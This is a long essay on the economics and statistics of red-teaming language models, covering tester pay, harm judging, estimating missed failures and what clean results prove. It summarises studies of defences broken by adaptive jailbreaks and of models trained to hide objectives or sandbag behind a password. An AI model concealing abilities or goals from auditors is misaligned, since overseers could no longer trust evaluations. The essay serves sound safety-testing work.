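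Even at that price, many testers would sensibly stay with the easy findings. A tester who looks only for serious flaws has a 46% chance (0.95^15) of finding none in the campaign's 15 days, and someone with rent to pay may not accept that risk of earning nothing. Paying $180 a day for logged work, plus a $400 bonus for a serious flaw, removes most of the risk at the same average cost. A day spent looking for a serious flaw then pays $180 + 5% × $400 = $200 on average, and a tester who finds nothing in 15 days still earns $2,700.

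### Deciding what counts as a finding

Paying testers per finding makes their income depend on someone's judgement of harm, and people disagree a good deal about harm. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks for success. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the original attacker. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

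Developers can use software to judge whether outputs are harmful, but the verdicts of different programs differ too. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to the evaluating program, and 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight common evaluators on identical outputs from two small, older models. Of 520 responses from one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark flagged 10 as harmful, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 40, and a human annotator counted 26.

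At a hypothetical price of $20 a finding, the same work would earn $200 under one program and $800 under the other. Of the moderation tool's 40 findings, 32 seem to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The tool checks the response without the request, and reacts to the word "bomb" even in a refusal. A tester could have earned $640 for showing that the safeguards worked. The human labels came from one person and may also be wrong, but recognizing that a refusal is not a successful attack takes no expertise.

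One remedy is to write the scoring rules before testing begins. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, does this. Graders score the user's request before reading the answer, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine the severity. Graders also treat a conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool are scored as the tool. If pay depends on severity, a tester need not earn as much for ten trivial findings as for one serious one.

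### Pressure, secrecy and strain

Testers may hold back for reasons unrelated to how much they are paid. One outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues that on the fifth day of a test the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another described breaking into a weather-forecasting system and pausing its sensors, after which angry managers ordered the team to stop. Such findings are unwelcome partly because they come late; eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after the software had been built. Testers may also be too junior to insist. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that testers can report few problems for reasons other than the model being safe.

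Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to learn of such pressure. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues note in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that organisations encourage or require red teamers to keep their discoveries confidential. A tester who believes a manager buried a finding may therefore be unable to tell anyone outside the organisation.

The work can also be distressing. Pendse and colleagues point out that, unlike content moderators, red teamers have to help create harmful material, often by playing someone vicious for hours. They cite earlier reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt among red teamers. Most of Ren and colleagues' interviewees got no formal psychological support from their employers. Anthropic's crowd workers, however, said they enjoyed the task and felt few negative emotions. Nobody knows how common serious strain is, partly because surveys reach so few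 testers. In the survey reported in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), only 9 of the 67 respondents did any red teaming.

Anthropic let its workers pick topics they could tolerate, which may explain the difference. Assigning targets to fix patchy coverage takes away that choice and may make the work harder to bear. *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict, based on sessions with 11 crowd workers, 15 task designers and 3 employees of crowd-work platforms. Workers wanted to be able to stop when a task upset them, and to earn more for distressing work. Designers wanted every task completed, and some feared that clear warnings or filters would leave them with too few workers.

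This affects coverage as well as welfare. If testers quietly skip what upsets them, the gaps will be concentrated in the most disturbing harm areas, where the developer needs coverage most. Weidinger and colleagues built rest and opt-out steps into their tasks. A developer could also pay testers for the time they worked before opting out, record the combination as untested and assign it to someone else.

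### People, programs and persistence

Human testing costs so much that few people outside industry do it at scale, according to *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Automation is an obvious alternative. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website that challenges people to break 30 protected AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

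This does not show that automation would have helped the others as much. Users chose whether to write a program, and those who did may have been more skilled or determined. The researchers also sorted sessions partly by volume, counting those with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between people who made many attempts and people who made few. Users who succeeded by hand were often quicker than those who succeeded with automation. One got a secret out of a model on the twelfth try by asking for the answer to a riddle. An automated session on another challenge failed 613 times before it succeeded, and few people would have made that many attempts by hand.

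The Crucible data are better evidence about persistence. Only about 2% of single attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. On the hardest challenge, 311 people made 55,201 attempts and 14 of them solved it. A small team with a week to test that system could easily have reported that nobody could break it.

A later study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks. An automated search that learned from its failures got past both more than 95% of the time, and human testers found 265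 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Those testers took part in a public contest that had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people. Together they broke every scenario, while the fixed attacks broke none. Shared equally, the prize money would have been less than $40 a person, so a bounty can attract a lot of effort for little money. But it is impossible to tell from this contest how much of the testers' success came from the prizes, because there were also many more of them than in an ordinary test team and they could adapt as they went.

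Together these studies suggest that an attacker's persistence and ability to learn from failure matter more than whether the attacker is a person or a program. Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, but Ren and colleagues found that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automation but did not trust or rely on the tools they had. One outsourced tester did automate part of the work, using scripts to collect false stories from the web and ChatGPT to rewrite each one in many versions.

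### Spotting poor effort and paying for better

Some poor effort is easy to see in the records. Template attacks appear as long runs of prompts that differ by a word or two. Sorting the attempts by subject, as Weidinger and colleagues did, shows whether testers clustered on easy harms. A quota leaves a pattern in the timing. Suppose a contract pays for up to ten findings a day, and a tester logs the tenth by two o'clock every afternoon and nothing after it. That tester stopped because further findings that day paid nothing, and the model may have had many more failures to find.

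A report of no problems is the hardest to judge, because it could follow sixty serious attempts or none, and a reader can tell which only from a log of the attempts. Even an honest tester may have done too little. Manual sessions on Crucible averaged eight attempts, and if each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, all eight would fail 85% of the time.

Developers can pay for failed attempts, provided that the tester records the prompt, the response and the idea behind it. This gives testers a reason to work on hard targets and to write down what did not work. It also gives them a new way to cheat, because they can use a template to produce failures as easily as findings. To discourage this, the developer could pay only for attempts that differ in approach, and have someone read a sample.

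Another remedy is to have two people or teams test the same combinations without seeing each other's work, as in the invented campaign. This doubles the cost per combination, but it can expose a tester who reports nothing where a colleague found several failures. The overlap also helps estimate how many failures both missed. The developer must pay both teams in full when they find the same flaw, because paying only the first to report it gives testers a reason to rush and to avoid obvious places where a colleague has probably already looked.

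A second person can review each tester's results. In STAR, two people judged each conversation and gave their reasons. If their judgements were far apart, a third person read both arguments and gave a separate verdict. The researchers kept all the judgements, so later readers could see which findings were disputed. Reviewers should also look at some of the attempts that testers marked as failures, because a tester who does not recognise a slur will record a successful attack as a safe answer.

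## Estimating the failures that testers have not found

At the end of the invented campaign, the developer has a list of failures and wants to know how many the testers missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey a forest. They catch some of the beetles, sort them into species, and estimate how many species they have not yet caught. Their methods apply to testing if each kind of failure counts as a species and each report of a failure as one caught beetle.

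### How often something new turns up

Suppose the testers file 400 reports and a reviewer sorts them into 80 kinds of failure. Of these, 50 first appear in days 1 to 5, 21 in days 6 to 10 and 9 in days 11 to 15. A graph of the running total is called a discovery curve, and this one is levelling off. Each later period produced a little over 40% as many new kinds as the one before. If that pattern continued indefinitely, the testers would find about seven more kinds.

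Similar reasoning can help testers decide when to stop. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer feeds another program millions of altered inputs to try to make it fail. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, describes a rule that would stop the fuzzer once it covers fewer than, say, 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes.

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 with credit to Alan Turing, makes better use of the reports by estimating the chance that the next one will describe a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 24 of the 80 kinds have one report each, and there are 400 reports in total, the chance is 24 ÷ 400, or 6%. The testers file about 27 reports a day, so if they continue they should expect about 1.6 new kinds a day, close to the 1.8 a day of the last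 five days.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds. It squares the number of kinds seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number already found. If 12 kinds have two reports each, the estimate is 80 + 24² ÷ (2 × 12) = 104, which leaves 24 kinds still to be found. That is more than three times the answer from extending the curve. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) treats Chao1 as a lower bound, so the 24 is better read as a minimum. In that paper, four methods gave estimates ranging from about 3,100 to 5,800 microbe species for the same sample of Hawaiian soil.

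In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought these methods into software testing. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images, and treated each path that an input could take through the program as a "species".

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of all paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
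| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 7 in a million | 78% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 98% |

The estimates correctly suggested that more fuzzing would find little. Six more days raised the number of paths to only 5,392, and the program never crashed. But the estimate that the fuzzer had found 98% of paths after 24 hours was too high, because it implied a total of about 5,200, fewer than the fuzzer later found. Böhme also showed that the time since the last new path, an obvious measure for testers to watch, is a poor guide because it can change ten-thousandfold within a minute.

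A red team tries far fewer inputs than a fuzzer, so its Good-Turing estimate comes with a weaker guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that depends only on the number of independent observations. With 400 reports, it places the 6% figure within about 26 percentage points of the truth, at 95% confidence. The real error is usually much smaller, since the guarantee covers the worst case, but guaranteeing an error of at most one point would take about 257,000 reports.

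### Why a curve can flatten too soon

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every report is drawn independently, and in the same way, from the same pool. Red teamers break this assumption in several ways. For example, if a tester who is paid per finding uses a template to file 400 more copies of a well-known failure, the estimated chance of finding something new halves to 24 ÷ 800, or 3%, although nobody has learned anything about the model.

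Testers also learn from near misses, which suggest better attacks, so a failure that was hard to find at first may become easier to find. Many fuzzers similarly build on inputs that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such campaigns. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might need a campaign many times longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

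An automated attacker can also become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs in which the attacker adapted to what worked. By round 12, its prompts were 37% to 39% less varied and relied more on hypothetical scenarios, while its success rate was still above its starting level. Part of the drop in variety came from changes in prompt length. A developer counting new kinds of failure in such a campaign might see the count level off because the attacker had narrowed its approach.

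The estimate can also be too high, because when one test reveals many new things, each of them counts as seen once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of unexplored code. The number of code elements seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the standard formula gives a probability of 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. They correct this by counting the runs that contain at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. A red team may need the same correction if a single long conversation exposes five new kinds of failure.

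The estimate also depends on how a reviewer sorts the reports. Suppose that 6 of the 24 kinds seen once are familiar failures that testers described in unfamiliar words. Correcting this leaves 74 kinds, 18 of them seen once, and the estimated total drops from 104 to about 87. Reviewers in Anthropic's early red teaming often disagreed about what counted as a success, so errors of this size seem likely.

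Even a perfect estimate covers only the failures that these testers would eventually find with their current methods. Böhme notes that his results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that attacks a model, repairs it and attacks it again. The discovery rate fell from 63.5% to 4.3%, which the paper presents as evidence that the repair eliminated the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities. A different attacker might discover others, as adaptive attackers did when they broke the published defences.

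It is also unclear whether searching uses up the supply of flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in vulnerability research, one study of mature software found no clear depletion, while another found that flaws declined in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) say that identifying the point at which further fuzzing gains nothing is still an open problem. They set out to test a proposed rule that the estimates become trustworthy once the number of items seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The invented campaign, with 24 items seen once and 12 seen twice, would not have met this rule.

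### Comparing two teams' findings

Comparing the lists from the invented campaign's two separate teams gives a different estimate. Suppose team A finds 60 kinds of failure, team B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Team B has then found half of what A found. If B is equally good at finding the failures that A missed, B's 50 are half of all the kinds of failure there are. The total would then be 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. Together the teams have found 80, so 20 would remain.

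This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate how many animals there are by marking those they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have long used it on the results of code and design inspections. A common version with a correction for small numbers gives an estimate of 99 kinds of failure in total, with a 95% interval from 84 to 115, which would mean the teams missed between 4 and 35.

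The calculation requires the two searches to be independent, and every failure to be about equally easy to find. Suppose instead that there are really 400 failures. Forty are easy, and team A finds 90% of them and team B 80%. The other 360 are hard, and A finds 1 in 15 of them and B 1 in 20. On average, this is what happens:

| | Failures | A finds | B finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
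| Easy | 40 | 36 | 32 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 360 | 24 | 18 | 1.2 | 319.2 |
| Total | 400 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 320 |

The developer sees the same counts of 60, 50 and 30, and calculates that 20 failures remain when 320 actually remain. The interval from 84 to 115 does not help, because it accounts for chance but not for a wrong assumption. Nearly all the missed failures are hard to find, and they may include some that only a determined attacker would find.

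If a reviewer could label each finding as easy or hard, the developer could estimate the two groups separately. For the hard group, the average figures give the right answer, 24 × 18 ÷ 1.2 = 360. But a real campaign produces a whole number of shared findings. One shared hard failure would give an estimate of 432, and two would give 216. About three times in ten there would be none, and the formula would divide by zero.

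A developer can at least show how much the estimate depends on assuming that the two teams' findings are independent. B found 30 of the 60 failures that A found, so its odds of finding each one were even. If its odds were also even on the failures that A missed, the 20 it found there imply that both teams missed another 20. If B's odds on those failures were half as good, both teams missed 40, and if they were a quarter as good, 80. In the example with 400 failures, they are one-sixteenth as good, so both teams missed 320. Reporting a range like this would be more honest than reporting 20, though someone still has to decide how wide to make it.

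### Teams that are too alike or too different

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested how well capture-recapture could estimate the number of actions AI agents had taken, including those missing from every log. The true number was known, and a test system replayed recorded sessions of the agents while interruptions caused its logs to lose some of the actions.

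Theodoro first compared the logs with a separate record of what the agents had changed by the end. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks, and counting them as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. When Theodoro compared only two logs that had suffered the same interruptions, a similar interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. The two logs tended to miss the same actions, so their agreement was weak evidence of what both had missed.

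Two teams of contractors with the same training and briefing may resemble those two logs. They may try the same well-known attacks, find the same easy failures and miss the same hard ones, and the developer may then conclude from the large overlap that few failures remain. Evidence from ordinary software suggests that more varied searchers can overlap very little. *SoK* cites an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year.

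Making the teams as different as possible causes the opposite problem. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) used two programs to generate tests for AI agents that answer questions about company data. One generated ordinary questions and found mistakes in database queries, while the other generated attacks and found leaks of confidential details. Together they found 24 new failures, but none was found by both, so the formula gives no finite total. The lack of overlap was partly intended, since the programs were designed to find different kinds of failure. Estimation works better when two teams look for the same failures by different means, such as human testers and an automated attacker with the same list of harms.

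A reviewer must also decide when two reports describe the same failure. Wrongly treating 5 of the 30 shared failures as different raises the estimated number still unfound from 20 to 35, while wrongly merging 5 pairs of distinct failures lowers it to about 11. In one simulated setting, Theodoro found that matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, cut the share of intervals that contained the true number from about 95% to 40%. Both teams must also test the same version of the model. If A tests one checkpoint and B tests a later one with some of the flaws repaired, the repairs themselves shrink the overlap.

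A third team helps because the developer can then see whether some pairs of teams agree more than they should. But all such estimates rest on an assumption about the failures nobody found, and the developer cannot test it with the data. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the assumption failed because logs were about a fifth more likely to lose records of actions that the third source could not detect. Only 19% of the intervals contained the true number, but they were hardly wider than before, so their width gave little sign of the error.

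### Little use on language models so far

Few published examples, even from 2025 and 2026, apply either method to red teaming a language model, and the closest ones estimate something else. Theodoro mentions a 2026 project that uses capture-recapture to judge how complete language-model security audits of web applications are, and another that used it to count labelling errors but got intervals too wide to improve on a plain count. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies species estimators to the companies and websites that models mention. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses Good-Turing to estimate how much of what a machine-learning system encounters in use was too rare in its data, and notes that such estimates have rarely been linked to deployment risk.

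*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) comes closer by predicting how likely a harmful response becomes as the number of requests grows. Its forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method is useful for harms the developer has already thought to measure, but it does not estimate how many kinds of harm the developer has missed.

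*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studied prompts that had produced no failure in five tries, some of which failed when tried more often. A program used the prompts' wording and their similarity to others to pick the 10% of these prompts that seemed most likely to fail. They contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for one model and 18.7% for another, compared with the 10% expected from a random selection of the same size. A developer with limited testing time could therefore find more hidden failures by concentrating on such prompts than by retesting all of them equally.

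Reporting habits may partly explain why the estimates are so rare. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores red teaming on six measures, including how many vulnerabilities it finds per unit of time and how new they are, but none estimates how many remain. A report that lists each failure only once also leaves out the duplicates that Good-Turing estimation requires. Capture-recapture needs only three numbers, and any reader could calculate the estimate if a system card gave how many failures each of two outside groups found and how many both found.

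### Planting faults for testers to find

A more direct approach is to plant faults in the model, without telling the testers what they are, and count how many the testers report. Suppose the developer in the invented campaign plants ten faults and the testers find seven. Their detection rate is 70%, but with only ten faults the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

If the testers also found 70% of the real faults, the 80 they found came from a total of about 114. Given the interval around that rate, the total could be from 86 to about 230. Planting 50 faults and finding 35 would narrow the range to between 97 and 144. But testers may find planted faults at a different rate from real ones. In the example with 400 failures, the two teams together found 98% of the easy ones, 11% of the hard ones and 20% overall. A developer whose testers found seven of ten planted faults in that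 campaign would have planted mostly easy ones without being able to tell.

Researchers have planted faults in language models and run blind exercises, in which the people searching are not told what the fault is. Marks and colleagues (2025) had four teams examine a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four teams were also looking for the same fault, so the result is weak evidence of how often they would find a different one.

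The exercise also lacked decoys, harmless models that a team could wrongly accuse. Decoys matter because a team that suspects every model will catch all the bad ones. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a procedure that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind is being tested.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which concealed their abilities on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were hiding abilities. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagging all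 three decoys. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 for tossing a coin.

The most useful technique was to train a model briefly on a correct answer to a test question, which revealed the full ability of both models that were hiding it. But this sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

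### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Taylor and colleagues explain why their planted faults could be either too hard or too easy to find. They trained the models directly to hide their abilities, which may have made the behaviour harder to detect than if it had arisen by accident. But a model that responds to a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. They decline to estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, including those from an easier practice round, and one team of investigators.

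*AuditBench* provides many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The scoring was generous, because an investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

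The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. One tool that altered the target's internal workings to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%.

The agent's success rate varied widely around this average, depending on the behaviour. In ordinary conversation, it identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the tendency to defer in 41. If a developer had planted only one of these behaviours, the choice would have determined whether Petri appeared to help or hinder the agent.

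The detection rate also depended partly on how the researchers planted the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of the models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it, using the same list of behaviours for both. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on those trained on conversations, and most of the benefit disappeared when the training against confession was stronger. Nobody knows which method, if either, produces faults most like those that arise by accident.

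A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by using a fault that arose in ordinary training instead of a planted one. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had such a fault. The developer could include an old checkpoint like that among the new ones, without telling the contractors, and see whether they report the problem. Few such checkpoints exist, experienced testers may recognise a famous one, and all of them have faults that somebody eventually noticed.

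## How much safety a clean result can prove

When testers find no failures, how reassuring that is depends on how many tests they ran, how much the tests varied, and how closely the tests resembled what people will ask after release.

Suppose the developer in the invented campaign runs 600 automated prompts in one harm area, alongside the contractors' work, and none produces a harmful answer. If the model fails on a share p of such prompts, and each prompt is an independent trial, the chance of 600 clean answers is (1 − p)^600. That chance is 55% if the failure rate is 0.1%, so a clean result would be unsurprising, but 5% if the rate is 0.5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

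The same reasoning works for any number of trials. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A failure rate of 0.5% would mean 50,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 600 clean prompts cannot rule out 50,000 failures. The developer would need 600,000 clean prompts to lower that limit to 50.

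### Prompts that share a template

Test prompts are rarely independent. Suppose the 600 prompts come from 20 templates, each with 30 versions that differ by a few words. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so testers learn less from the thirtieth version than from the first.

The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 30 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 600 prompts are equivalent to about 600 ÷ 3.9 = 154 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a limit of 1.9% instead of 0.5%.

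Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own failure rate. For the invented prompts, that model gives a limit of about 1.1%. By either method, the clean result is weaker than it looked. Writing 200 templates with three versions each would raise the effective sample from 154 to 500 without adding any prompts. The developer also has to estimate ρ from other data, such as an earlier model's failures, because a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster.

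### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to calculate how far a clean result should change a reader's earlier opinion of the model, which an upper limit does not show. Suppose the harm rate is either 1 in 100, which would be unacceptable, or 1 in 200, which would be acceptable. The ratio is the chance of a clean result at the worse rate divided by the chance at the better one. For 600 independent prompts, it is (0.99 ÷ 0.995)^600, or about 0.05. Multiplying the earlier odds of the worse rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a reader who started at 50:50 should now put the chance of the worse rate at about 5%.

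The same 600 prompts are much less informative about rarer harms:

| Worse rate and better rate | Likelihood ratio of 600 clean prompts | Chance of the worse rate, starting from 50% | Prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 and 1 in 200 | 0.05 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.74 | 43% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 29,956 |

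False certification, in the last column, means that a model with the worse failure rate gets a clean result by luck. The chance that a model with a clean result has the worse rate can be higher than the 5% chance of false certification. With 299 prompts, a model that fails once in 100 has a 5% chance of passing, but one that fails once in 200 has only a 22% chance. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still see an 18% chance that a model that passed has the worse one.

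The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

Kaur then reverses the calculation to find what the largest affordable test could show. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the worse rate is the true one if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that below this boundary, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates. A stricter scoring rule that counts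 borderline answers as failures can also move a harm above the boundary, because it raises the failure rate.

The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and developers can exceed it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Ten times as many independent prompts would lower the boundary tenfold. But queries that one model writes from one instruction probably resemble one another, so 100,000 of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent queries.

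Of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined, seven had the 299 prompts needed to test for a harm rate of 1 in 100. The largest had 2,100 prompts, too few to test for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur assumed these harm rates, and the suites measure different things. One, for example, tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The figures therefore describe the suites' sizes more than their quality.

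Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes more prompts. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 23%.

### Why a skilled campaign counts as one trial

These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but a skilled tester uses each failed attack to plan the next. Kaur therefore counts a hundred such prompts from one expert as a single trial, and says a second trial requires a different tester who knows nothing of the first attempt. The invented campaign has two teams, so it provides at most two trials for each harm area, however many prompts they send. If the teams had the same training and instructions, it provides fewer than two.

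One such trial can still provide substantial evidence. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one-ninth. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

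Kaur chose the 90% and 10% rates to illustrate the calculation, and they do not describe any real team. The result depends heavily on the rates. If a campaign would break unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time, five separate clean campaigns would provide 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above. If testers catch an unsafe model 58% of the time, the success rate of the AuditBench agent with its best tool, and wrongly flag an acceptable one as unsafe 10% of the time (an invented figure), a clean result provides only 1.1 bits.

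A developer can estimate the first rate by planting faults, if testers find planted faults about as often as real ones. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. That rate can also be high, as it was for the harmless decoys in the sandbagging exercise.

Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive testing can get around the boundary for very rare harms. The boundary would move if skilled testers needed far fewer attempts than the formula implies. The campaign example does not show that they do, because it assumes the relevant rates rather than measuring them.

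### What a success rate counts

Even a correct calculation is misleading if the counts behind it are wrong. Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of these rates are unsound.

One common problem is that reported success rates depend on the number of tries. An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. Its own attack had 392 tries at each request and needed only one success, while the rival had one scored answer. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an older open model, plain harmful requests 50 times each at a setting that makes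 answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. In another study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 published attacks had scored 88%.

If the developer in the invented example collected one answer to each of the 600 prompts, a clean result puts an upper limit on how often a user who asks once will get a harmful answer, but not on how often a user who asks fifty times will get one.

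The prompts may also fail to represent the harm being tested. One set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence of danger, and a low one may only mean that the model refuses harmless questions.

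Judges also make errors. In one of the paper's examples, two models both fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it misses more harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second, so the measured failure rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. In a clean test, only missed harmful answers matter. If the judge in the invented example recognises only 76% of harmful answers, the limit of 0.5% rises to 0.5 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.66%.

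Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. One real failure proves that the model can fail, however many attempts the testers made.

### What a developer would have to publish

Kaur proposes a reporting template for clean results, with one entry for each model and category of harm. This is a shortened version for the invented prompts:

| Field | Entry |
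|---|---|
| What counts as one trial | One prompt |
| Trials and failures | 600 and 0 |
| Answers per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation within a template | 0.1, borrowed from an earlier model |
| Effective sample | 154 |
| Upper limit, ignoring the templates | 0.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for the templates | 1.1% |
| How often the test catches a model known to be unsafe | Not measured |
| How often it flags an acceptable model | Not measured |
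| Similarity to real use | Not measured |

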